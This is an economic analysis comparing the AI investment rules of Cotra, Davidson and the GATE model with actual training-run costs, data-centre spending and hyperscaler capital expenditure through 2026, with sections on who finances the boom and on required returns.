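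More spending may also not make a large enough training run possible. *GATE* cites research by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. GATE leaves out this limit and assumes that more hardware allows more training. If no run could exceed 10²⁸ FLOP, AI could do only about 70% of tasks however many chips the planner bought, even with the best software and the most inference that GATE allows.

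Slow adoption would also lower the value of early spending. In GATE, digital workers start producing as soon as AI can do a task and compute is available. Fradkin points out that large parts of the economy, such as housing and medical research, face political and practical obstacles that cheap AI labour doesn't remove. Benzell adds that world growth above 20% would require much more output from people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. If companies took five years to start using each new ability, the present value of the benefits would fall by about 37% at the 9.35% discount rate.

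Market power could reduce investment further. A company with few competitors might charge high prices for digital workers, so customers would use fewer of them than the planner would. With many competitors, prices would fall and each company would keep less of the value it created. Benzell also expects rival companies to duplicate one another's training, and would divide GATE's training compute by five to represent five leading developers. This would lower the share of tasks AI can do by about 10 percentage points in the period between the start of new automation and full automation.

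Competition can also increase spending, since companies may invest heavily to beat their rivals. Fradkin guesses that companies' failure to capture the benefits matters more.

GATE's cost equation gives a rough idea of how large these effects would have to be. The last dollar's worth of chips costs $1,680 with a $25 trillion hardware budget and $45 with a $200 billion one. Investors would choose the smaller budget if they valued an extra chip at about 1/37 of what the planner does. If the planner spends only $10 trillion on hardware, the fraction is about 1/19.

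Ordinary business problems could produce such a discount. Suppose that a company expects to keep 10% of the value it creates, waits five years for customers to adopt its product, and sees a 50% chance that the project will earn nothing:

0.10 × 0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 1/32

At that value, hardware spending would fall from $25 trillion to about $250 billion. The inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores other changes to the plan, but it shows that investors could rationally spend that much less than the planner.

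Only part of this discount would be evidence of underinvestment. A company that ignores the 90% of benefits that go to other people invests less than is best for society, unless its work also does enough harm to offset those benefits. But slow adoption and failed projects are losses for society too, so the planner should count them. The misspecified model therefore probably explains a large part of the gap, although society could still gain from spending more than private companies do. GATE can't show how much more, because its only correction for lost benefits covers research but not chips.

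### Criticism from the other side

Some AI researchers think GATE is too conservative. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, objects that its assumptions effectively ignore AI that works faster or better than people. The scenario the website labels as the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. Potlogea and Ho add that GATE leaves out rapid self-improvement through software alone, as well as technological progress outside AI.

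More capable AI would not necessarily justify more spending on chips. If AI could improve its own software quickly, each chip would be worth more, but developers would need fewer of them to reach full automation. The planner might then reach full automation sooner while spending less than $25 trillion. Greenblatt's criticism is therefore a clearer argument for predicting faster growth than for GATE's investment figure.

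### Other models since GATE

Two later models avoid GATE's jump in spending by starting from different information. One, described in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, starts with actual and expected investment by large technology companies and calculates how big a boom would justify it. With estimated spending of $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, the model implies that average economic growth rises from 2% to 7% a year, an extraordinary boom but much smaller than GATE's. The method assumes that companies invest rationally, so it can't be used to test whether they invest too little.

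*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes paths for AI's abilities and calculates their effects on output, wages and employment up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Assuming the paths keeps an implausible investment result from driving the forecast, but it leaves open how much money each path would require.

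## The three rules against actual spending

For 2025, the spending rules in biological anchors, the compute-centric framework and GATE give figures from under $100 million to $25 trillion. The figures differ mostly because the rules measure different things, ranging from the cost of a single training run to a year's total spending on AI chips, data centres and research.

Actual spending has a similar spread. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on the computation to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. It puts the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. Amazon as a whole expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Comparing a company's capital expenditure with Cotra's rule, or the cost of one model with GATE's, will give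 a result that is wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### From one training run to world investment

To put Cotra's rule on the same footing as GATE's, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute investment goes with a run of a given cost. One way to do this takes four assumptions:

- The largest run takes 10% of what its developer spends on computation for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share for all final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.
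- Research and development takes 70% of the developer's computation, and customers use the rest. This is a guess.
- The developer uses 12.5% of the world's AI computation. Epoch AI estimates 10% to 15% for OpenAI at the end of 2025.
- The world invests $1.90 in a year for every dollar's worth of computation it uses, because buyers are adding capacity for later years. This follows if investment grows 70% a year, hardware lasts four years, and hardware makes up 80% of the cost of computation.

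Together they give:

compute investment ÷ cost of largest run = 1.9 / (0.10 × 0.70 × 0.125) ≈ 217

A $1 billion run therefore corresponds to about $220 billion of compute investment. The same ratio gives $106 billion for Grok 4. The hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet) had capital expenditures of $416 billion in 2025, about 850 times the cost of Grok 4, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Some of that paid for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. OpenAI's 9.6% also covers several models, so its largest run took a smaller share than the calculation assumes. The table uses both ratios, 220 and 850, for Cotra's rule.

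Davidson's rule needs only a small adjustment. It starts from AI chip sales of about $20 billion in 2022 and grows them by 20% a year. If chips make up half the cost of a data centre, compute investment is twice chip sales. That share is plausible, since Google, as quoted by Fitzgerald, puts about 65% of its infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment.

GATE already measures compute investment. Its entries for 2026 and 2030 assume that AI keeps its first-year share of output and that output grows by 3% a year, much more slowly than in the model.

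| Yearly investment | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, converted from one run | $220 billion to $850 billion | $310 billion to $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion |
| Davidson, AI chips and data centres | $73 billion | $89 billion | $200 billion |
| GATE, compute only | more than $11 trillion | more than $11 trillion | more than $12 trillion |
| GATE, compute and research | $25 trillion | $26 trillion | $29 trillion |
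| Actual: hyperscalers' capital expenditure | $416 billion | $777 billion (estimate) | $1.2 trillion (analysts' forecast) |
| Actual: all data centres worldwide | $726 billion | more than $1 trillion (estimate) | |

Cotra's converted range includes the actual figures, but the range is so wide that this only weakly supports her rule. The cost of a single run is a better test.

### Investment in dollars and as a share of output

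The worldwide figures come from the research firm Dell'Oro, reported in Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). World output is about $120 trillion a year, so data centre spending was about 0.6% of it in 2025 and will be more than 0.8% in 2026. These shares are upper limits for AI spending, because many data centres store files and run ordinary software.

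Official statistics allow a stricter estimate for the United States. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI-related investment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of roughly $250 billion. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022.

The estimate combines Census Bureau figures for data-centre construction, Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for computers, and Epoch AI's estimate for networking equipment. No official series separates AI computers from the rest, so Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes any spending above that trend to AI. If companies have cut their other computer purchases to pay for AI, the estimate is too low.

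That 0.8% is close to Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, but her ceiling applies to a single training run. Training Grok 4 cost less than 0.002% of US GDP.

Davidson's rule is too low on any of these measures. It gives $89 billion for the whole world in 2026, but AI investment in the United States alone was already running at almost three times that. His starting value was reasonable for 2022, so most of the error comes from the growth rate. The hyperscalers' spending grows about 54% a year between 2023 and 2026, using continuous compounding as he does. He expected 20% before wake-up and 22% after it, and would have been surprised by anything above 40%.

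Higher prices can't explain all of this. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If computation per dollar improves by 26% a year, as Davidson assumed, spending at constant prices has grown about 65% a year.

Davidson based his limit on how fast the chip industry can build factories. But AI chips were a small part of that industry in 2022, and manufacturers can switch existing factories to AI chips much faster than they can build new ones. His limit may still apply once AI takes most of the advanced chip-making capacity.

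GATE, by contrast, overestimates spending. Its planner's compute investment for 2025 was about 15 times what the world's data centres received. At 70% growth a year, spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would pass $11 trillion in about 2031. The analysts whose forecasts Vanguard collected instead expect the hyperscalers to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay close to that level until 2030. However, such forecasts have recently been much too low. Early in 2025, Dell'Oro expected data-centre spending to reach $1 trillion only in 2029.

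### The cost of the largest run

The next table gives the cost of a single training run under each rule that sets one. The superforecasters' figures come from the 2022 tournament. GATE's planner also decides how much to spend on training, but the $25 trillion result doesn't list the largest run separately.

| Cost of the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020 dollars) | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
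| Davidson, no wake-up before 2030 | $95 million | $200 million | $4 billion |
| Davidson, wake-up at the start of 2023 | $150 million | $390 million | $19 billion |
| Superforecasters' medians | $38 million | $41 million | $57 million |
| Actual: largest known run | $490 million | at least $490 million | |

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. The first multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The second added the cost of electricity to the part of the chips' value that the training run used up. Both methods gave $490 million, but they depend on the same estimate of chip hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI.

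Prices have risen by about a quarter since 2020, so Cotra's $1 billion is about $1.25 billion in 2025 money. Grok 4 cost two-fifths of that, somewhat more than her conservative estimate of $300 million. Davidson's figure was about a fifth of the actual cost, or a third if wake-up came in 2023.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database through July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which is still hundreds of millions of dollars. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing a more expensive run.

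Two rough calculations suggest that the true maximum is higher. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Li's *Welcome to the AGI Era* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If the run took 100 days and each chip cost $2 to $4 an hour, the computation cost between $480 million and $960 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of that went to research and a tenth of the research money to final runs, Anthropic was spending about $2 billion a year on final runs, spread over several models. A $1 billion run in 2026 is therefore plausible, and Cotra's figure, about $1.8 billion in today's money, is probably too high by less than a factor of four.

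Some people in the industry expected much more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two years. No known run has cost close to $10 billion, although the industry could easily afford one.

One reason is that developers spend so much on experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of computation to test training methods before they commit to a long run. OpenAI's computation for research alone cost about 10 times as much as its final runs, before staff and data. That is already the top of Cotra's range for the ratio of a whole project's cost to that of its final run. OpenAI's research budget also pays for work on later models, so the two ratios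 aren't quite the same. But if 10 is about right, the largest run of 2040 would cost well below the $100 billion she settled on.

### The superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), between June and October 2022. Thirty-one or 32 superforecasters answered each question corresponding to Cotra's inputs. Their median forecasts were $35 million for the largest run of 2024 and a doubling every 8.4 years after that, which implies about $300 million for the largest run of 2050.

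xAI passed that figure 25 years early. Even the top of the superforecasters' range, which started at $70 million and doubled every 6.7 years, wouldn't have reached the cost of Grok 4 until the 2040s. The forecast for 2024 failed sooner still. If Grok 4 cost ten times as much as GPT-4, GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and OpenAI had finished training it before the tournament closed.

According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters estimated the current cost of a run and added a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked what a company could afford and would gain. The forecasters' method would have worked well for a mature technology. It also started from published models, although the question covered unreleased ones too, and the forecasters' written arguments don't mention that the most expensive run might be unreleased. The tournament's experts, most of whom did not specialise in AI, were closer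 to Cotra than the forecasters were, by about a factor of ten.

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was much closer than the superforecasters' path. Hers was too high by a factor of about 2.5 after inflation, while theirs was too low by a factor of about 13. But she overestimated spending in earlier years. She had expected a training run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, and GPT-4, which came out more than a year later, cost less.

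Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) came closest to forecasting the cost of the largest training run. Its estimate for 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% range from $55 million to $1.5 billion, based on a trend that the author adjusted by judgement. It projected that costs would then grow by 58% a year and reach 1% of US GDP in 2040, two years earlier than under Cotra's rule. The range for that date, 2033 to 2062, shows how uncertain forecasts based on data from before 2023 were.

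### How close is "pretty close"?

The retrospective by Astral Codex Ten compares growth rates instead of sums. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, in which Crox replaced the original inputs with Epoch AI's data and its projections for the next few years. According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 10.7 is the product of a 3.6-fold rise in computation and a threefold rise in algorithmic efficiency. In the retrospective's assessment, both forecasters were "pretty close" on willingness to spend and more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

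The original reports support this only in part. Their rules imply these yearly multiples:

| Rule | Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cost of the largest run | 4.0× |
| Cotra, after 2025 | Cost of the largest run | 1.4× |
| Davidson, 2022 to 2030 | Cost of the largest run | 2.1× |
| Davidson, 2022 to 2030 | World spending on computation | 1.2× |

The expected 3.6-fold growth matches Davidson's model, in which the cost of the largest training run grows 2.1-fold, computation per dollar 1.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold, for a product of about 3.6. Cotra's inputs give about 7-fold growth before 2025 and 2.4-fold afterwards.

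The retrospective also defines willingness to spend as the money that companies will put into chips and data centres, and treats the length of training runs as a separate factor that Cotra and Davidson ignored. But Cotra used the term for the cost of a run, which already depends on its length, since a developer who trains for twice as long on the same chips pays twice as much. The right comparison is therefore with the growth of computation divided by the growth of computation per dollar:

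3.6 / 1.3 ≈ 2.8

Davidson's growth factor of 2.1 a year is fairly close to the actual 2.8. Cotra's 4.0 was too fast for the years before 2025, and her 1.4 looks too slow for the years after. After five years of growth at 2.8, a training run costs about four times as much as it would at 2.1, and more than 30 times as much as it would at 1.4.

Neither Cotra nor Davidson predicted the boom in data centres. Cotra's rule doesn't cover it, and Davidson expected world spending on computation to grow by about a fifth each year. His forecast for the largest training run was more accurate because he expected developers to devote a larger share of the world's chips to it.

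The retrospective is right that the most important error was underestimating algorithmic progress. For Davidson's model, faster algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a log scale, and growth in raw computation explains the rest. When Crox used Epoch AI's numbers, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

### Has wake-up happened?

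Spending has sped up. By Vanguard's figures, the hyperscalers' spending grew 35% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, fell 3% in 2023, then grew 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and an estimated 87% in 2026. From filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Epoch AI found that five companies' cash capital expenditure grew about 70% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. Sales of AI chips surged in 2023, before the companies' total spending did, so the change began within about a year of the release of ChatGPT.

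World spending changed most, whereas in Davidson's model wake-up mainly speeds up spending on the largest run. The cost of the largest run rose tenfold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4. That is 99% a year in Davidson's terms, close to the 97% he gave for the period after wake-up. But if no run had cost more than Grok 4 by July 2026, the average since GPT-4 falls to 69%, slightly below his rate for the period before wake-up, though a single undisclosed run could change that result.

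In 2023, AI was probably far from Davidson's trigger for wake-up, which is the ability to do 6% of cognitive tasks. The models of that time could draft text and write short programs but seldom finished a longer job without a person's help. Davidson's central scenario puts the trigger at 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Judging by growth in training computation of about fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2023 used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Even Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls short by a factor of about 370 after counting three years of threefold annual gains in algorithms. At 10.7-fold growth a year, wake-up would come around the start of 2028.

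Those thresholds may be too high, since the models of late 2026 can do much more than the ones Davidson knew. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The share for the whole economy is presumably lower, because AI research suits AI unusually well. But spending had been speeding up for more than two years before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development.

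The most likely explanation is that investors responded to what they expected of AI. Davidson thought impressive demonstrations could prompt this response, but his simulation can't include it because it has only the 6% trigger.

### Why nobody can observe 6%

A direct test of the trigger would need a list of all cognitive tasks, the value of each in 2020, and a judgement of which ones AI could readily do. Available measures don't cover this. A survey of 1,106 employed US adults, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that one in five now hands AI some work that once went to a coworker or contractor. Because the survey result counts workers rather than tasks, the share of work involved depends on how much each person hands over. It would be 6% of all working hours if each handed over work equal to 30% of a full job, and 0.5% if each handed over an hour a week.

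The tasks AI is used for also differ from the tasks it can do. Liability may lead a hospital to keep people on a task that AI can do, and a company may give AI a task it does badly.

The baseline also matters. GATE's starting share of 10% partly reflects automation from before modern AI. If Davidson's trigger used that definition, wake-up would have come long before anyone had built a language model. His definition excludes what ordinary software already did in 2020, but many products now combine AI with ordinary software, and it is hard to say which of them does the task.

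### Wrong numbers and wrong rules

A rule can fail to match actual spending because one of its numbers is wrong or because its form is wrong. A better number fixes only the first kind of error.

Cotra's forecast for the cost of the largest training run seems to be off mostly because of a wrong number. If the run starts at $490 million in 2025 and its cost doubles every year, close to the average rate from GPT-4 to July 2026, it reaches 1% of US GDP in about 2035 instead of 2042. The form of Cotra's rule may also be wrong. Anthropic's spending on computation has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, apparently much faster than the cost of the largest run has grown since Grok 4. If developers keep moving money from the final run to experiments and to longer computation for each answer, AI can improve quickly while the cost of the largest run barely changes.

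Davidson's rule would have given nearly the right investment in 2026 with a growth rate of about 54% instead of 20% or 22%. Its trigger is harder to fix. The rule switches once from one steady rate to another, whereas actual growth has risen three years in a row. Three years are too few to rule out a steady rate with some noise, but the timing is stronger evidence against the rule. If expectations drive investment, a lower threshold, such as 1%, would fit only by accident, because the same level of ability could lead to very different spending depending on what people expected next. Davidson's view that supply would limit growth after wake-up has held up better. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

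Different settings, such as a lower probability of full automation, could also lower GATE's $25 trillion. But no setting can reproduce the way companies keep changing their plans. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend roughly $640 billion that year, and by October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. All four already expect to spend more in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". By default, GATE's planner never has a reason to revise its plan. Even with the uncertainty add-on at its default settings, the planner gets no new information until AI can do far more than it could in 2026.

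## Who would have to supply the money

A data centre costs money for years before it earns any, so somebody has to pay in advance, usually in the hope of a return. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI do not model this financing, but each spending rule implies something about who provides it.

| Rule | Who pays | What repays them | What stops them paying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | A large technology company or a government | Expected profits, which the formula leaves out | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
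| Davidson | Governments, militaries and technology companies | Nothing in the model | Chip production, and later 10% of GWP |
| GATE | One household that stands for the whole world | Higher consumption in later years | The consumption it gives up today |

### Cotra: a company, then perhaps a government

Cotra based her estimate for 2040 on a technology company with cash and good credit, and her ceiling on government programmes. According to Rohin Shah's summary of her draft for the Alignment Newsletter, the ceiling assumes that a government might spend 1% of GDP a year on transformative AI for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final training run, the run costs 1% of one year's GDP.

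When spending reaches the ceiling in 2042, the training run costs about $400 billion and the whole project about $2 trillion. Cotra's highest estimate of what one company could raise by about 2040 was $600 billion. Her rule therefore implies that a government, a group of companies or a much richer company would have to take over the funding by then, although she never says so.

Shah forecast somewhat lower spending than Cotra did. He thought her figures were closer to upper limits than to predictions. Her evidence supports that reading, since cash and credit show how much a company could spend but not whether it would expect to get the money back.

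Interest rates don't affect Cotra's spending path either. A company that borrows $300 billion and repays it after five years owes $383 billion at 5% interest and $603 billion at 15%, yet under her rule the largest training run costs the same in both cases. The cost of capital enters only through the price of computation, which Cotra based on rental rates, since rent has to cover the return that the owner of the chips expects.

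In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) gave an example of a criticism that could improve a model like hers. A critic might point out that she had only guessed at the path of spending, and that developers can reinvest what early AI systems earn. She added that a forecaster might hesitate to accept this correction alone, because one simplification that makes the forecast too slow may offset another that makes it too fast.

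Cotra treated revenue as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. She said that if it arrived as early as 2025, she would have put too much weight on how little AI was earning. She also inferred from the small number of AI products that building more of them would not have been hugely profitable. The writer Gwern replied that organisations were slow to change, and that automating one task gains little while the tasks around it remain manual. If Gwern is right, a useful model may earn little for years, and developers will need outside money to build its successors in the meantime.

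### Davidson: money that follows belief

The *Takeoff speeds report* says that after wake-up, governments, militaries and technology companies increase investment as fast as they can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. Davidson does not model lenders, shareholders or the returns they would require, and he later conceded this gap.

His wage-based ceiling suggests that by the time spending reaches 10% of GWP, employers are renting chips with money that once paid workers. Before then, somebody has to buy the chips without knowing how much rent they will bring in.

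On the path from wake-up in the earlier section, the world spends about $3.3 trillion on computation in the first five years. If chips last four years, chips bought for $2.9 trillion are still running at the end. By a rough calculation, their owners would need about $900 billion a year after operating costs to earn a 10% annual return, or $1.1 trillion to earn 20%. By then AI can do more than 20% of cognitive tasks, work that Davidson values at about $10 trillion a year, so the owners would have to collect about a tenth of that value.

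That share is plausible, but price competition could push it lower. Under Davidson's rule the buying continues either way.

Chipmakers also have to raise money. Davidson puts the semiconductor industry's revenue at about $550 billion and its investment in factories and equipment at about $130 billion. At the same ratio, chip sales of $1 trillion would require about $240 billion of investment a year. A factory takes two to five years to build, so the chipmaker commits its money long before orders arrive. If an AI company loses confidence and stops ordering, the chipmaker can't recover the cost of an idle factory. Davidson treats chip production as a physical limit, but it is also partly a financial one, because cautious chipmakers will build less than they could.

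### GATE: one household that owns everything

All the money in GATE comes from world output. One household saves, works and owns the data centres, so it has no one to borrow from and no debt to default on. The model also has no prices or wages.

In practice, the people who give up consumption may not be the ones who gain. If much of what workers now earn shifts to the owners of AI, GATE's household still receives that income, as returns on capital instead of wages. A real worker who loses a job to AI gains only from cheaper goods, unless the worker owns shares in AI companies or a government redistributes the companies' profits. People who expect to lose have little reason to consume less to speed up the change.

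### When investors would choose the planner's plan

Under certain conditions, competing investors would arrive at the same plan as GATE's planner without coordinating, a result economists call the first welfare theorem. A company buys a chip if the chip's future earnings, discounted at the market interest rate, exceed its price. Households save more until the interest rate just compensates them for waiting. If prices reflect every benefit and cost, companies and households both weigh consumption today against consumption later as the planner does.

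Golub cites this result in his review. It requires sufficiently complete markets and no spillovers from research, though he adds that it could hold even with spillovers if markets for intellectual property paid inventors for the benefits that others receive. *GATE* similarly claims that the planner may give a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive.

None of these conditions holds well for AI. If markets were complete, people could trade today for money in any future year and under any outcome. A worker could buy insurance that pays out if AI takes over half of all jobs by 2035. Someone who expected to be rich in 2040 could borrow against that wealth now. Hardly anyone can do either, because lenders can't be sure of being repaid and insurers can't easily price the risk.

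Spillovers are also large, because research results spread through publications, staff who change jobs, and rivals who study a finished product.

The theorem also assumes that no company can influence prices, which is hard to reconcile with the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 an hour to run, and customers use it for a billion hours. The developer has to charge $2 an hour to recover its costs. A rival that has already trained an equally good model gains from any price above $1, so competition pushes the price towards $1, and neither company recovers the cost of training. Investors who foresee this will pay for training only if they expect the developer to keep some control over its price.

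That control also excludes customers who would pay $1.50 for an hour but not $2. GATE's planner avoids this problem by paying for training out of general output and then using the model wherever it is worth more than its running cost. A private company would need a subsidy to do the same.

Most of these failures reduce investment below the planner's level, although a race for a monopoly could raise it above that level. A planner model can't show which effect is stronger. According to *GATE*, it also can't capture how market concentration affects developers' decisions to withhold or speed up a release.

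### The return GATE requires

GATE has no interest rate, but its exchange rate between dollars in different years implies the return that an investment must earn. If consumption per person grows at rate g, a dollar consumed a year from now is worth e^(−β − η × g) dollars today. An investment with return r turns one dollar into e^r dollars over that year, so it breaks even when:

e^r × e^(−β − η × g) = 1

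Taking logarithms gives r = β + η × g, or:

**required return = discount rate + risk aversion × growth of consumption per person**

With GATE's defaults and growth of 10% a year, the required return is 5% + 1.45 × 10% = 19.5%. The table's last column shows what a fixed income of $100 a year forever is worth at each rate.

| Growth of consumption per person | Required return | What $1 must become in ten years | Value today of $100 a year for ever |
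|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | $1.65 | $2,000 |
| 3% | 9.4% | $2.55 | $1,070 |
| 10% | 19.5% | $7.03 | $513 |
| 23% | 38.4% | $46 | $261 |

The required return depends more on risk aversion than on the discount rate. *GATE* allows discount rates from 3% to 7%, which give required returns of 17.5% to 21.5% at 10% growth. It allows risk aversion from 1 to 6, which gives 15% to 65%. One passage in the paper uses a risk aversion of 1.5 instead of 1.45, but this raises the required return by only half a percentage point.

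In a market, everyone who borrows would face these rates, including home buyers and governments refinancing old debts. If people came to expect 10% growth instead of 3%, an asset that pays a fixed income would lose about half its value, so its owners would bear part of the cost of an AI boom before AI companies spent any more money.

The boom would discourage investment in chips less than investment in longer-lived assets. Chips in GATE wear out at 30% a year, and hardware efficiency initially improves by 27.5% a year, so a new chip soon undercuts an old one. Ignoring adjustment costs, a chip has to earn:

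required return + wear + loss of value to newer chips = 19.5% + 30% + 27.5% = 77% of its price a year

With 3% growth, chips must already earn about 67% of their price each year, so the boom raises that figure by only 15%. Ordinary capital wears out at 6.5% a year, and the boom raises what it must earn each year from about 16% to 26% of its price, an increase of almost two thirds. A rise in interest rates would therefore affect housing and power stations much more than chips. Data centres also need power stations, but GATE doesn't treat power stations separately.

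Actual interest rates are hard to compare with GATE's. In 2025 the US government could borrow for ten years at about 2% above inflation. With GATE's preferences, consumption growth of 2% would imply a required return of 7.9%, which is closer to the long-run return on shares. A low bond yield is therefore weak evidence about what investors expect from AI. A change in yields would be better evidence, because raising expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise GATE's required return by 11.6 percentage points.

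### Nearly all of the world's saving

*GATE* puts world gross saving at about 27% of GWP. Gross saving is the output that people, companies and governments don't consume, including what they spend on replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Potlogea and Ho put the planner's AI investment for 2025 at 24% of GWP, which would take almost nine tenths of gross saving.

| Spending | Share of GWP | Share of world saving |
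|---|---|---|
| Cotra's ceiling, as a five-year project | 0.25% a year | 1% |
| All data centres worldwide, 2026 | just over 0.8% | 3% |
| Davidson, five years after wake-up | 1% | 4% |
| Davidson's ceiling | 10% | 37% |
| GATE with the R&D wedge and doubt about automation | 15% | 56% |
| GATE's default settings | 24% | 89% |

At GATE's starting values, replacing worn-out capital also takes about 27% of GWP, because Epoch AI estimated the world's capital stock by assuming that saving roughly covers depreciation. If the world kept replacing that capital and added GATE's investment in AI, consumption would have to fall by about a third. If consumption stayed the same instead, only 3% of GWP would be left for other investment, and the stock of houses, roads, factories and other capital would shrink by nearly 6% in a year. The planner can also cut both consumption and capital replacement, but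 the cuts together have to free the same amount of output.

No single investor controls the world's saving, and much of it is profit that companies reinvest in their own businesses or money that households put into the homes they live in. China, which saves more than 40% of its GDP, supplies over a quarter of the total, and its savers can't freely buy American data centres. To raise 24% of GWP, AI companies would have to outbid nearly every other borrower in the world, or governments would have to raise it through taxes.

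Under Cotra's and Davidson's rules, AI spending is small compared with world saving, at least in the early years, so the constraint is whether the people who hold the money will supply it to AI companies.

### Adding a revenue limit and a borrowing limit

Under the simplest financial constraint, AI companies can invest only what they have earned after paying for staff and for the computation that serves customers. A looser constraint lets them also borrow up to some multiple of those earnings.

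Suppose AI companies have $200 billion of earnings to invest in the first year, and this sum grows by 20% a year. Lenders allow the companies' total debt to reach twice the year's earnings. The companies start without debt and refinance their loans as they fall due. The example leaves out interest, which would reduce what they could spend. Cotra's path is her 2026 figure converted to total compute investment at the lower ratio from the previous section, and Davidson's starts at wake-up. The columns marked "limited" show the most the companies could spend on each path. All figures are in billions of dollars.

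| Year | Earnings | Cotra | Cotra, limited | Davidson | Davidson, limited | GATE, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 310 | 310 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 240 | 438 | 438 | 498 | 498 | 320 |
| 3 | 288 | 620 | 556 | 621 | 406 | 384 |
| 4 | 346 | 877 | 461 | 774 | 461 | 461 |
| 5 | 415 | 1,240 | 553 | 964 | 553 | 553 |

Without borrowing, companies could spend only what they earn, which is less than any of the three rules requires. Spending would therefore equal earnings under all three, rising from $200 billion in the first year to $415 billion in the fifth.

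With borrowing, companies can follow Cotra's or Davidson's path for two years. They reach the debt limit in the third year. From the fourth, all three paths are the same again, and spending can grow only as fast as earnings. GATE's $25 trillion shrinks to $600 billion in the first year, and the planner might borrow more slowly than assumed in the table to avoid high adjustment costs.

Earnings growth matters most. If earnings grew by 40% a year instead of 20%, companies could follow either Cotra's or Davidson's path for all five years without reaching the debt limit. Earnings also depend on the investment, since better models attract more customers. A borrowing limit can therefore stop an investment that would have paid for itself, if lenders aren't convinced that it would.

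Adding such limits to Cotra's or Davidson's model would take one more line in the formula and a forecast of AI revenue. GATE would first need to include prices. A simpler substitute is a tax on hardware purchases, which *GATE* suggests as a way to simulate policy. If outside investors demanded an annual return 10 percentage points higher than the planner does, a chip would have to earn 87% of its price each year instead of 77%. A tax of about 13% would have the same effect.

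### Who paid in 2025

Large technology companies paid for most of the 2025 boom out of their own earnings. The figures below come from the companies' financial reports, with Microsoft's quarters rearranged to match the calendar year. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests.

| 2025 | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $165 billion | $91 billion | $73 billion |
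| Microsoft | $160 billion | $83 billion | $77 billion |
| Amazon | $140 billion | $128 billion | $11 billion |
| Meta | $116 billion | $72 billion | $44 billion |
| Total | about $580 billion | about $375 billion | about $205 billion |

This money came mostly from advertising, online shopping, software and ordinary cloud computing. The companies could therefore spend it before AI became profitable, as Cotra's argument about rich companies would predict. Shareholders still bear the cost, because the companies could have paid them the cash instead.

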